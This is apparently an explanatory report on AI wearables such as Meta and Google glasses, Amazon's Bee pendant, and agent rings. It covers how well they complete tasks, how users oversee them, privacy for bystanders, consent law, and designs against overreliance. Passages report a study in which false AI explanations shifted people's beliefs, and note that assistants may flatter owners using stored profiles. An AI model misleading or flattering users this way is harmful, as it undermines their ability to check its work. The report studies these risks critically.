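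The experiment used chatbots on a screen, and the researchers set out to mislead people. A pendant's summary is mostly accurate and isn't meant to mislead, so it would probably correct more false memories than it created. But if a summary wrongly records that the brother offered to pay, and his sister reads it several times, she may sincerely remember him saying it, and her memory would no longer be an independent check on the device.

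### A receipt, an email and a light bulb

Agents go further than scribes because they act on what they see and hear. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one built into Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The glasses send sound and about one picture a second to Google's Gemini, which talks to the wearer. When the wearer asks for a task to be done, Gemini passes the request to OpenClaw, an agent that can use a web browser, email, a calendar and other software. Gemini then tells the wearer the result.

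Twelve people tried this system and two alternatives on the same four tasks. With a phone, they used the same kind of agent, but it couldn't see, so they had to describe everything to it. With the glasses alone, they could ask Gemini about what they saw but had to carry out the tasks by hand. The table gives the average time and success rate for each.

| Task | Glasses with agent | Phone with agent | Glasses, done by hand |
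|---|---|---|---|
| Make a note of a printed receipt | 102 s, 58% | 128 s, 100% | 149 s, 100% |
| Draft an email to a paper's author | 106 s, 83% | 131 s, 67% | 216 s, 100% |
| Look up a book and perhaps add it to a cart | 93 s, 100% | 101 s, 92% | 89 s, 92% |
| Control a smart light | 41 s, 100% | 32 s, 100% | 86 s, 100% |
| All four tasks | 85% | 90% | 98% |

The agent in the glasses made notes fastest on average, but it failed for five of the 12 people, mainly because it misread small print on the receipts. With the phone, participants had to read the receipt aloud or type it in, which was tedious but meant that a person had looked at every item. People who did the last step by hand also saw what they were writing.

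Redoing failed work can cancel the time an agent saves. If every wearer with a failed note noticed and redid it by hand, taking the usual 149 seconds, the average time per note would rise from 102 seconds to 164, which is slower than writing every note by hand. On email, the agent would still be faster even with the redone work, at about 142 seconds against 216. Wearers who never learn of the failures can't tell which tasks make sense to delegate.

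Participants didn't seem to notice the differences in overall success, which ranged from 85% to 98%. After using each system, they rated their confidence that it had completed the tasks correctly. The averages were 5.08 out of 7 for the glasses with the agent, 5.00 for the phone and 5.08 for working by hand, though one participant did say that "you will always have to double check". Each rating covered all four tasks, so nobody knows how confident the five people with bad notes were about those notes. With only 12 participants, the differences in success and the agent's lead over the phone on time could be due to chance.

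Liu and colleagues also wore the glasses for an average of 14 days each and made 555 requests. The four of them developed the glasses, so they are not typical users and are likely to forgive the device's faults. Even so, they didn't trust it to email important contacts or buy things without checking on a screen. They sometimes couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had failed silently, and one compared giving a command to a lottery.

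In one case, a researcher asked about a printed paper without realising that it was no longer in view. The agent used an earlier picture and did what the researcher wanted. An agent that does this can act on something the wearer isn't looking at. If it had picked the wrong paper, the researcher would have had no obvious sign of the mistake.

### Three clicks for success

A ring from Microsoft Research gives its user even less information. Zhao, Amores and colleagues (2026) designed the ring in *AI at your Fingertips* so that users could hand over a task and forget about it. The user presses a pad on the ring, feels a short buzz, whispers a request and lets go. The ring then clicks twice to confirm that it has sent the request. When the agent finishes, three short clicks mean success and four long buzzes mean failure.

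A second AI model supervises the agent. It corrects likely mistakes in the transcript, for example changing "media stock" to "NVIDIA stock", and prompts the agent to continue if it stops halfway. It also reads the agent's log and decides whether the ring should click three times to signal success, so the signal is based on one AI's judgement of another's work. If the user had meant media stocks, the ring could still signal success for a well-made presentation about NVIDIA.

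Eleven people used the ring for three tasks while simulating situations such as walking or driving. They emailed themselves meeting notes, organised a hike with friends, and had the agent analyse share prices and make slides. They rated their confidence after feeling only the vibrations, and again after the researchers replayed the task with spoken updates. Finally, they saw the result on a screen.

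| Average confidence (1 to 7) | Meeting notes | Hike | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring had sent the request (vibration only) | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Agent had done the task correctly (vibration only) | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

People were fairly sure the ring had heard them but much less sure the agent had done what they asked. Some couldn't tell one vibration from another, especially when busy with the driving task. Spoken updates raised confidence in the result by about two points.

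This doesn't yet show that speech helps people supervise an agent. The agent completed every task, so people were right to be more confident. They also heard the updates on their second encounter with each task, when they might have felt more confident anyway. A better test would include some tasks that the agent got wrong, to see whether people were less confident about those. Spoken updates would be harmful if they made people just as confident about the failures.

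The participants had a working agent but hesitated to use it. One would have been "very worried" about having it write to a manager. Their doubts are interesting because much of the research on automation is about people who trust it too much.

### How often should it ask?

An agent can let people supervise it by asking before it acts, as Meta's Charm is meant to do before purchases, but every question interrupts them. One participant in the ring study didn't want to hear about each step while driving.

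A rough rule is that asking is worthwhile when

e × c × H > k

where e is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the user notices this when asked, H is the cost of the mistake and k is the cost of the interruption. If 5% of actions are wrong, the user catches half of those, and a question takes ten seconds, then asking pays off only for mistakes that would cost more than 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. (These numbers are invented.) A wrong colour on a smart light doesn't come close. An email to the wrong person easily might.

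But c probably falls as the number of questions rises. The researchers who wore VisionClaw made about ten requests on each day they used it, and the agent used its tools an average of 3.2 times per request. If it asked about every step, it would ask roughly 32 questions a day. People who have approved 30 harmless steps are likely to approve the next one without listening, and saying yes aloud takes even less effort than clicking.

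Suppose three of those 32 steps are hard to undo, and the agent gets such steps wrong 5% of the time. If the wearer hears all 32 questions and catches 30% of the serious mistakes, about one gets through every ten days. If the agent asks only about the three hard-to-undo steps and she catches 80%, about one gets through every 33 days. Asking less often would then be less annoying and let fewer serious mistakes through. The percentages are guesses, and neither study measured how often people approve a wrong action.

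Fewer questions help only if the agent asks the right ones. A purchase is easy to recognise as serious, but a note recording a receipt looks harmless until the wearer uses it to claim expenses. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, for instance whether the user wants the easiest or the hardest of three trails. That prevents misunderstandings about what the user wants, but it doesn't catch a misread receipt, because the request was clear and the agent was not uncertain.

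The agent's wording when it asks also matters. "Shall I save the note?" gives the wearer nothing to check. "Saved: three items from the chemist, 43 pounds 20" takes a few seconds longer, but she can compare it with the receipt while it is still in her hand.

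## What does ambient capture do to the privacy of wearers and bystanders?

Ambient capture builds up a detailed record of wearers' health, work and relationships, which companies may keep and strangers may see. It also records bystanders, often without their knowledge and with no practical way for them to refuse. Several of the safeguards companies offer help only wearers or only bystanders.

Much of the evidence on privacy comes from wearables that people have bought, unlike most of the research on checking and flattery. The main study of bystanders, however, asked people to imagine someone recording them.

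### A diagnosis at dinner

Ana wears a pendant to dinner with four friends. One of them, Ben, mentions that he has epilepsy and hasn't told his employer. If the pendant is Amazon's Bee, his remark goes through several stages of processing, and Ana is the only person at the table who has agreed to any of them.

The microphone in Bee, a wearable pendant, picks up nearby conversation. The pendant's light glows red when the owner has muted the device, not when it is recording, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always listening*. A friend who sees no light could easily conclude that the pendant is off.

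Software then turns the speech into text and summarises it. Most of this happens in the cloud, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as Bee's own, so Ben's remark may pass through the systems of companies he has never dealt with. The result can also be wrong. Users and journalists have reported that Bee mistook background media for real speech and produced "memories" of conversations that never happened. If the note records the wrong illness for Ben, he can't correct it because he can't see it.

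According to TechRadar's *If you felt like Amazon could eavesdrop on you before*, Bee discards the audio after processing it but keeps the transcript until the owner deletes it. Amazon says only customers have access to their transcripts and summaries. If so, no employee reads Ben's remark, but Ana can search for it, copy it or forward it to anyone.

When someone talks to the assistant in Meta's glasses, the recording includes any background sound. If Ana asked her glasses to find a taxi while Ben was talking, the recording could include his words. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), trained reviewers may listen to the recording, and Meta may use it to train its speech technology. Meta changes the pitch of recordings before anyone reviews them, which makes Ben harder to recognise but doesn't hide what he said.

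Ana can delete the recording, and Meta then stops using it. Ben would have to find out about the recording and ask her to delete it. Deleting it also doesn't retract a summary that Ana has already emailed, and a company can't easily remove one recording's influence from a model it has already trained.

Finally, a lawyer or the police may want the record. In its device policy, Meta (2025) cites its general terms on legal requests as one basis for sharing account information. If Ben's employer dismissed him and he sued, the employer's lawyers might try to get Ana's transcript to find out what he had said about his health. Bee users have no audio to hand over, but they do have transcripts. If Amazon really can't read them, the lawyers would have to get Ana's transcript from her.

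### What the companies keep

Google announced the privacy commitments for its first Gemini glasses in November 2026, in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026). The details in the table's Google row come from *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026). The other rows are based on what Meta and Bee have published or told journalists.

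| Data | What the company keeps | For how long | Who or what may see it | Trains models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta glasses: requests to the assistant | Sound, including background sound, and transcripts | Up to a year, or up to 90 days after Meta detects an accidental recording | Software and trained reviewers | Yes |
| Meta glasses: photos and videos for the gallery | Nothing, unless the owner shares them or uses them with Meta AI | – | The owner | Not unless shared |
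| Bee: conversations | Transcripts and summaries, no sound | Until the owner deletes them | The owner, and anyone they share with | No |
| Google glasses: images for Gemini | Nothing in the owner's Gemini history | – | Gemini, after the glasses redact bystanders' faces | No |

These policies can change after someone has bought the device. In April 2025 Meta emailed owners that they could no longer turn off the storage of voice recordings, though they could still delete them, according to MacRumors (2025). Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* adds that owners in the European Union can still opt out because privacy law there is stricter. Bee's promises have been more stable. In July 2025 eWeek reported that the start-up's policy was not to store audio or use it for training, and to let users delete their data at any time. Since buying the company, Amazon has kept the promise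 not to store audio.

Accounts conflict on what happens to videos started by voice command. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says the footage goes to Meta's servers along with the command, according to virtual.reality.news. The Decoder reported that a Meta spokesperson said in 2025 that photos and videos taken by voice command stay on the owner's phone and aren't used to train Meta's models unless the owner shares them. Owners can avoid this uncertainty by starting the recording with the button instead.

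Shoppers are more likely to hear about photos than about voice recordings. A briefing for staff at Sunglass Hut, which sells Meta's glasses, advises them to acknowledge customers' concerns honestly while "shifting the focus to photo privacy" and the recording light, the areas where Meta's promises are strongest.

### Reviewers in Nairobi

In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Kenya had watched intimate footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses. They worked for Sama, a contractor that labelled and described images to train Meta's AI. They told the newspapers they had seen bank cards and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One worker thought the people in the videos had no idea, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording" (Fortune (2026)).

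The footage sometimes showed the owners or their partners, so the harm wasn't limited to strangers. Fortune attributes the footage to users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training, but The Decoder reports that users can't stop Meta's AI from processing their data. Both could be true if owners can refuse to share footage for training but can't use the assistant without sending images to Meta. Either way, agreeing to a setting months earlier is very different from agreeing to let a stranger watch a particular video.

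The investigation doesn't show how common such footage is, and rare accidents could explain what the workers saw. If one clip in 1,000 was intimate and a worker labelled 500 clips a day (both invented figures), that worker would see one every two days.

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the reports, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). But Meta's voice notice still allows human review.

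The reports also led to lawsuits. A case filed in California in March 2026 accused Meta of advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that the lawyers extended the case to bystanders on 31 August. The lawyers argue that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to a recording "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data", because Meta doesn't tell bystanders what happens when the owner uses the AI. Meta disputes the allegations and says it will fight them.

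By late September 2026, Meta faced several lawsuits over its smart glasses. In some, users allege that the glasses captured intimate footage of them and exposed it to reviewers abroad (MediaPost, *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses*, 2026). *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a 230-page complaint that combines wiretapping and product defect claims. The wiretapping claims could matter most to bystanders, who didn't buy the glasses and so can't easily argue that an advert misled them. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether Meta broke the law.

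### What wearers give and get

Wearers face a privacy risk from the profile a device is designed to build, as well as from leaks. Bee's "Daily Insights" track how its owner feels, themes that recur over weeks and "shifts in your relationships", according to BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*. Such a profile can reveal things that no single conversation does. Three mentions of a clinic, a cancelled trip and a quarrel about money may together reveal an illness or a failing marriage. Anyone who gets into the account would find these patterns already summarised, and the assistant may use them to flatter its owner.

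The profile includes other people too, since a record of Ana's relationships is also a record of her friends.

Wearers do get something in return. In *I grilled Even Realities’ CEO on the dystopian ethics*, a Tom's Guide journalist describes a late-night call to his wife when his attention slipped and she asked, "What was the last thing I said?" His Even Realities G2 glasses had been transcribing the call and showed him a summary in the lens. He credits them with saving the conversation but admits that they also let him stop listening. The company's chief executive argues that a display in the wearer's view keeps people more present than looking down at a phone. A record of what was said could matter much more to people with poor memory or hearing than it did to the journalist.

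Some benefits of wearable AI depend on recording nearly everything. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta had built prototype glasses with a "super sensing" feature, which collects sound continuously and takes a photo every few seconds so the wearer can later ask what they saw or heard (MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026)). TechRadar's *Meta's super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works* suggests that such glasses could remind people to take their keys, tell them whether there is milk in the fridge, or recall the present a friend wanted.

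If the glasses took one photo every five seconds for 12 hours, they would take 8,640 a day, too many for anyone to check for pictures of other people's children or a colleague's laptop screen. In July, Meta's executives hadn't settled the rules for the feature, called super sensing, but they reportedly didn't want the recording light to come on while it was running. No product with super sensing appears to have come out by early December.

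### What bystanders want

Wearers and bystanders disagree about recording, though less than the public debate suggests. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 525 people in China about camera glasses in six situations, including a street, a hospital, a meeting room and a gym. They asked 232 current or potential users to imagine wearing the glasses, and the other 293 people to imagine being near someone wearing them.

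| | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Average concern about privacy (1 to 7) | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Consider the recording light sufficient | 41% | 35% |
| Think the light is too small and easy to miss | 42% | 43% |
| Want a sound as well | 72% | 59% |
| Want a notification on bystanders' phones | 41% | 25% |
| Want the wearer to tell people | 35% | 60% |

The half-point difference in concern is fairly small, since answers varied much more within each group. Wearers and bystanders disagreed more about control. In the gym, bystanders' desire for a say in how footage was shared was about one point higher than wearers' willingness to give it. The gap was 0.8 points on whether the wearer should ask first. Yet the average wearer considered recording in a gym slightly more reasonable than unreasonable.

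Most wearers liked the idea of telling people that they are being recorded, which is free and needs no new technology. Bystanders were less keen, perhaps because they can't count on a stranger to tell them.

Between 65% and 90% of bystanders, depending on the situation, said they would do something about the recording, usually avoid the camera. Between a quarter and a half said they would ask the wearer to stop, and very few said they would complain to the authorities. The participants were responding to an imagined encounter, and people may be less willing to act in a real one. They were also unusually well educated, and fewer than a quarter of those answering as wearers had ever used such glasses.

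Wearers who were more familiar with the glasses were less concerned about privacy, but this was not true of bystanders. Wearers' experience with the glasses may reduce their concern, or people who worry less about privacy may be more likely to buy them.

### Does anyone notice the light?

Nobody seems to have measured how often people notice a recording light in everyday life. Wang and colleagues showed their participants where the light was before asking about it, so the survey measured opinions of a light people already knew about. Gao and colleagues similarly criticize research on ordinary use of camera glasses for relying on wearers' accounts of bystanders instead of measuring what bystanders detect.

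People are likely to miss the light. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says it is small and that not everyone knows what it means (EPIC's *AI wearables want to remember everything*). A blind bystander can't see it, and neither can someone on the other end of a phone call, like the Tom's Guide journalist's wife.

Some owners also tamper with the light. Meta (2026) acknowledges "sophisticated efforts to modify or destroy" it. Second-generation glasses already disabled the camera when something covered the light, and in July 2026 Meta announced an update that also disables the camera after physical damage to the light (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Meta removes adverts for tampering services and takes legal action against the sellers. These measures should stop casual attempts, but Meta has not said how many modified glasses they catch.

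Even an intact light signals only some uses of the camera. Meta says it shows that the wearer is taking a photo or video for the gallery. The amended lawsuit focuses instead on the assistant's use of the camera to answer questions. Meta rejected a loud shutter sound as impractical at a distance, although a sound was the most popular addition in the Chinese survey.

### Putting a name to a face

Face recognition would make a brief glimpse of a bystander much more revealing. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was working on face recognition for its glasses, and in November the feature was still a reported plan. Some other glasses can already recognise faces and generate a virtual contact card, according to Yuan and colleagues.

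Face recognition in smart glasses can help someone who can't remember names. But even if it identifies only friends who have agreed, the software has to examine strangers' faces too when it looks for a friend in a crowded room. The strangers get no benefit from this and can't opt out. The glasses could discard their faces immediately, but the strangers would have to trust the manufacturer's claim that they do.

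Google told CNN that it has no plans to add face recognition, now or in the future (KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*). It also bans apps in its Play store from using the glasses' camera to identify people in real time. Neither prevents someone from identifying a person later from a saved photo.

### One-party and all-party consent

Federal law in the United States lets people record conversations they take part in without telling anyone, unless they intend to use the recording to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Most states have the same rule, called one-party consent. About a dozen, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree, which is called all-party consent.

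New York requires only one party's consent to record a conversation, so Ana can legally record Ben at dinner there without telling him. In California she would probably need everyone's agreement, unless the restaurant was so crowded that nobody could reasonably expect privacy. If she tells her friends about the pendant and they keep talking, a court may treat that as agreement. Silence is weaker evidence of consent if the only warning was a light that nobody noticed or understood.

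Even in New York, a wearer can't legally record other people's private conversations. If she leaves the pendant on the table while she goes to the toilet, the recording may be illegal until she comes back, because none of the people still talking has agreed to it. Discarding the audio probably wouldn't help, because the federal law covers using a device to acquire what people say.

### The household exemption

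Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who handles information about identifiable people to have a legal basis for doing so, tell those people about it, and respect their rights, such as access and deletion. Handling health information usually also requires explicit consent or another specific justification.

However, the GDPR doesn't apply to individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes. If Ana has dinner in Paris and keeps the transcript to herself, this household exemption probably covers her. It wouldn't cover her if she put Ben's story on a public website, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that publishing people's details to the whole internet isn't a household activity. In 2014 the court also refused the exemption to a man whose home security camera filmed the public street. By that reasoning, the exemption may not cover someone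 whose glasses film continuously in the street, even if the wearer never shares the footage.

The exemption protects Ana, but not the company that provides the service. The company still has to justify handling Ben's health information, and he could ask for a copy or ask the company to delete it. But he would have to know which company to ask, and it would have to find his information in someone else's account. National law can also be stricter. In Germany, for example, secretly recording someone's private words can be a crime even among friends.

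### The same pendant at work

The next morning Ana forgets to mute the pendant before a meeting with three colleagues and a client who joins by video from California. In Europe, the household exemption no longer applies because this is work. In the United States, California's all-party consent rule may apply because the client is there, even if Ana is in New York. The conversation may also include business secrets that aren't hers to share with an AI company.

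Ana's colleagues may find it harder to object to recording than her friends did. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 35% of bystanders said they would passively accept recording in a professional setting, compared with 10% to 15% elsewhere. If Ana is the manager, her staff may agree to it because they don't want to annoy her. European regulators are sceptical of employees' consent for that reason. Human Resources Director's *New Meta smart glasses class action gives employers a reason to write* (2026) argues that employers should have a policy on smart glasses before they face a privacy dispute.

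Recording a meeting can still be useful because it frees people from taking notes and gives them something to check when they disagree later. A shared recorder that signals that it is recording and sends everyone the transcript would provide the same benefits as a private pendant, and the client could correct mistakes.

At dinner, the simplest solution is for Ana to offer to mute the pendant. She may be reluctant to ask because someone in a group will often object to being recorded. If each friend had a 20% chance of objecting (an invented figure), independently of the others, all four would agree only 41% of the time, and nine would all agree only 13% of the time. If she doesn't ask, she can still mute the pendant before a sensitive topic, but Ben mentioned his epilepsy without warning.

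### Leave the glasses at the door

Some venues have restricted smart glasses rather than leave their use up to individual visitors. Several in the United Kingdom, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, had done so by September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026). By November, some venues in New York had banned the glasses.

A ban on smart glasses spares customers from having to confront a stranger, which Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center says they may not feel safe doing. But it is hard to enforce, because the glasses look like ordinary ones and staff can't realistically inspect every pair. The owner may also need the prescription lenses to see. A blind customer who uses the glasses to read the menu would lose much more than someone who uses them for holiday videos, so a sensible rule would make exceptions. A rule about glasses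 also doesn't stop a pendant from recording the next table.

### Which problem does each answer solve?

Removing the camera from smart glasses eliminates the privacy risk from pictures for both wearers and bystanders, but not the risk from sound. The Even Realities glasses that transcribed a wife's side of a phone call have no camera, and Meta's new camera-free glasses still have microphones.

Processing data on the device would protect the wearer more than the bystander. If no data left Ana's pendant, no contractor could review her recordings and no company could train on them. Ben would benefit from that too, but he still wouldn't know he had been recorded, and Ana would still have the transcript. For now, though, glasses depend on the cloud. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says none of the AI features in Meta's glasses run locally.

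Google's commitments go further for bystanders. Its glasses, which go on sale on 10 December 2026, are designed to redact the faces of people nearby before Gemini processes an image, and to stop taking photos if someone covers or tampers with the light. Google says it won't use the images for training or advertising. But the redaction applies only when the wearer asks Gemini a question, so ordinary photos and videos still show bystanders' faces. Directional microphones focus on the wearer's voice by default, which should leave out some of what bystanders say.

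Pogorelec advises testing the redaction, tamper detection and microphones before allowing the glasses in a room with sensitive material, because Google describes only how these features are designed to work. Private AI Compute, Google's protected system for processing data in the cloud, isn't yet available on the glasses. Owners must agree not to record people without permission. Google may disable the glasses of those who break the rules, but it can enforce this protection for bystanders only if it learns of a violation.

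Google is also researching ways to alert people when glasses are nearby, though an alert does not give them a way to refuse being recorded. Google's product director, Juston Payne, told CNN that such an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" because it leaves people wondering what they are meant to do.

Some prototypes try to protect bystanders as well. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026) presents SITARA, which blurs faces as the camera captures them and can restore a face only with that person's consent. Because blurring is the default, it protects even bystanders who never notice the glasses. BystandARIA, described by Gao and colleagues, instead requires bystanders to carry a small light whose signal indicates whether the glasses should blur them. It detected the signals with 85% accuracy in controlled tests, but was sensitive to lighting, distance and movement.

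Another prototype in the same survey records audio only while the wearer is speaking, though it can still capture people who talk over them. This would suit someone who wants to dictate notes, but it wouldn't work for most Bee owners, who want a record of what other people said.

Discarding the audio, as Bee does, means that nobody can leak or replay Ben's voice, and it leaves less for a hacker to steal. But it also makes oversight harder because, as with doctors' notes, nobody can check a disputed transcript once the recording is gone. Keeping the audio for a day would let Ana check and correct the transcript, but it would also give someone another day to demand or steal the recording. Ana would have to ask Ben whether he would accept that risk to avoid a permanent mistake about his health, or would rather the pendant had never recorded him.

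## What helps wearers keep checking?

Muting the pendant would protect Ben, but it wouldn't help Ana notice when her assistant is wrong. Designers have tried making people think before they get an answer, giving them reasons, asking them questions and limiting when a device is on. Some of these designs make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but often they make people less likely to follow correct advice too. Nearly all the evidence comes from studies done on screens.

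A good remedy has to make wearers accept less wrong advice while still accepting about as much right advice. A study has to measure both to show that a remedy works. For example, a device could be so irritating that its owner ignored all its advice, in which case she would reject every wrong answer but also lose the help she bought it for.

### Think first, then see the answer

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its output. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. A hospital might require a doctor to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on the obvious one.

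People seem harder to mislead when they think first of their own accord. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that gave them some false information. Those who relied on it least tended to make sure they understood the task first, while the most reliant often skipped that step and copied whole paragraphs.

In the best-known test of forcing, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it.

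| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps cut the share of people who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. The three kinds of step worked about equally well. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have done worse when the AI was right. The figures in the table imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%.

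Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, and people gain 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lose 5 when it is right, then

change in accuracy = 19(1 − *p*) − 5*p*

When the AI is right 75% of the time, as in the experiment, forcing raises accuracy by one point. The gain disappears when the AI is right about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly four points, and it would be worthwhile only if each mistake it prevented mattered at least five times as much as each right answer it lost. This assumes that people would treat a better AI the same way, which they might not. Still, it suggests that a wearable with a good model should save forcing for questions where a mistake could be serious, such as the dose of a drug.

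People also found the forced versions more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). When a suggestion was wrong, they did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The benefit went mostly to people who enjoy hard thinking, who were also the ones who liked the forced versions less.

### Newer tests of forcing

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

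Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions on a language model's plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and put errors in three of the tasks. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and the rest did both or neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who considered changes accepted the most, but neither group differed detectably from people who got no questions. The ranking is also uncertain, because the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy in the paper's adjusted analysis instead of the highest. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, which is a reason not to choose a remedy based on which one users prefer.

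Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two hard logic questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice came plain, with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that didn't state the answer outright. The three changes to the plain advice made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally also less likely to follow good advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to choose between the AI's answer and their own, and only on the logic questions. The indirect guidance helped people stick to their own right answers but took them much longer.

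All of these participants, including those who got plain advice, had already committed to an answer. The experiment therefore shows what a warning or a hint adds to forcing, but not what forcing does on its own.

A wearable could use the same methods. The commuter's earpiece could ask which platform she expects before telling her, or pause before it answers. But 30 seconds is too long to wait for a platform number, and someone who has no idea of the answer gains little from guessing. Payment and immediate feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but an earpiece can seldom confirm its answer soon enough to give its owner that feedback.

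### Reasons through a pair of glasses

Well before the current products, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab built a wearable that listens to an argument and tells the wearer whether the speaker has supported it with evidence (*Wearable Reasoner*, 2020). According to *Trust Me, I'm an AI*, the device's classifier was right 90.5% of the time on average. In one mode, the device said only whether a claim had support, while in the other it also gave reasons by repeating some of the evidence when there was any.

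Participants judged arguments on divisive social issues. When given explanations, they found claims with evidence more reasonable than claims without it, and agreed with them more. MIT Media Lab's *Wearable Reasoner* project page reports that participants said they were happy to have a second opinion.

This is one of the few relevant experiments on a worn device, but it doesn't show that reasons help people catch an AI's mistakes. The result would look the same if wearers had believed whatever the device told them. Hearing the evidence a second time could also have made those claims more persuasive. And an argument can cite evidence and still be wrong, so a wearer who learns to prefer arguments with evidence may become easier to fool with a misleading statistic.

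Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated the truth of news headlines or trivia, then received an AI's verdict and could change their ratings. False explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, and more than false verdicts without an explanation. Explanations with faulty logic were less persuasive. So wearers may be better at noticing that a reason doesn't support the answer than at noticing that the reason itself is false.

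### Questions that prompt thought, and questions that reassure

An assistant can also turn its reasons into questions. For example, it could ask whether one case is enough to support an argument, instead of saying that the argument generalises from one case. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, compared such questions with ordinary explanations and with no help. Their 204 participants recognised logically flawed statements best when they got questions. According to an MIT Media Lab description of the project, questions also made people keener to check other sources.

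The AI in this experiment was always correct, so the study shows that questions can help people use good information, but it didn't test whether they protect people from bad information. A question based on a mistake ("Doesn't the label say it's safe with blood pressure tablets?") could mislead people as much as a wrong answer.

Assistants usually ask questions for a different reason, to find out what the user wants. These *clarifying questions* can make people check less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions with strict requirements, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant then got one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

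| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 s | 55 s |

The questions raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so people got no better at telling them apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because answers given after questions fit people's preferences better. But people were especially likely to miss mistakes on the topics the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of answers with such a mistake and 43% of answers with a mistake about something else. In the lock example, the assistant might ask whether the user wants to install the lock herself, then recommend one that she can install but that takes two weeks to arrive. She sees that the recommendation fits her answer and overlooks the missed deadline.

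Participants' general trust in the assistant didn't change detectably, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the effect. They read text on a screen and could compare the answer with a list of requirements beside it. A wearer who answers two spoken questions and then hears a recommendation has to remember her requirements, so the effect could be larger for her. The result illustrates why Microsoft, in its *AI-framed questioning* guidance, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises companies to test them with actual users.

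### An assistant for one task at a time

Another approach is to limit when the assistant is present. For *The Pen*, Tussa and Heredia (2026) built a pen-shaped assistant with a microphone, camera, speaker and vibration motor. The wearer puts it behind her ear when she starts a task, such as reading or working at a whiteboard, and puts it in her pocket when the task is over. She presses it once to take a photo or holds it down to ask a question, and it vibrates to signal what it is doing.

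Tussa and Heredia tested a wearable device with six people in sessions of 12 to 30 minutes. Participants found that taking the device off clearly ended the session, and they felt relieved that it was no longer involved. Putting it on marked the start much less clearly. One participant didn't feel the session had started until they pressed the device, and others wanted a sound or vibration to confirm the start.

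The difference makes sense because a device in a pocket plainly can't see the whiteboard, while a device behind the ear looks and feels the same whether it is off, waiting or recording. The press gives the wearer a decision to make, and the vibration confirms that the device has registered it.

Participants felt more in control, although failed photos sometimes interrupted their work. They were uncomfortable using the device around other people. Some also wanted it to offer help unasked, which would weaken the limits that gave them control. These are early impressions from six people in short sessions, and the study didn't measure whether anyone checked the answers.

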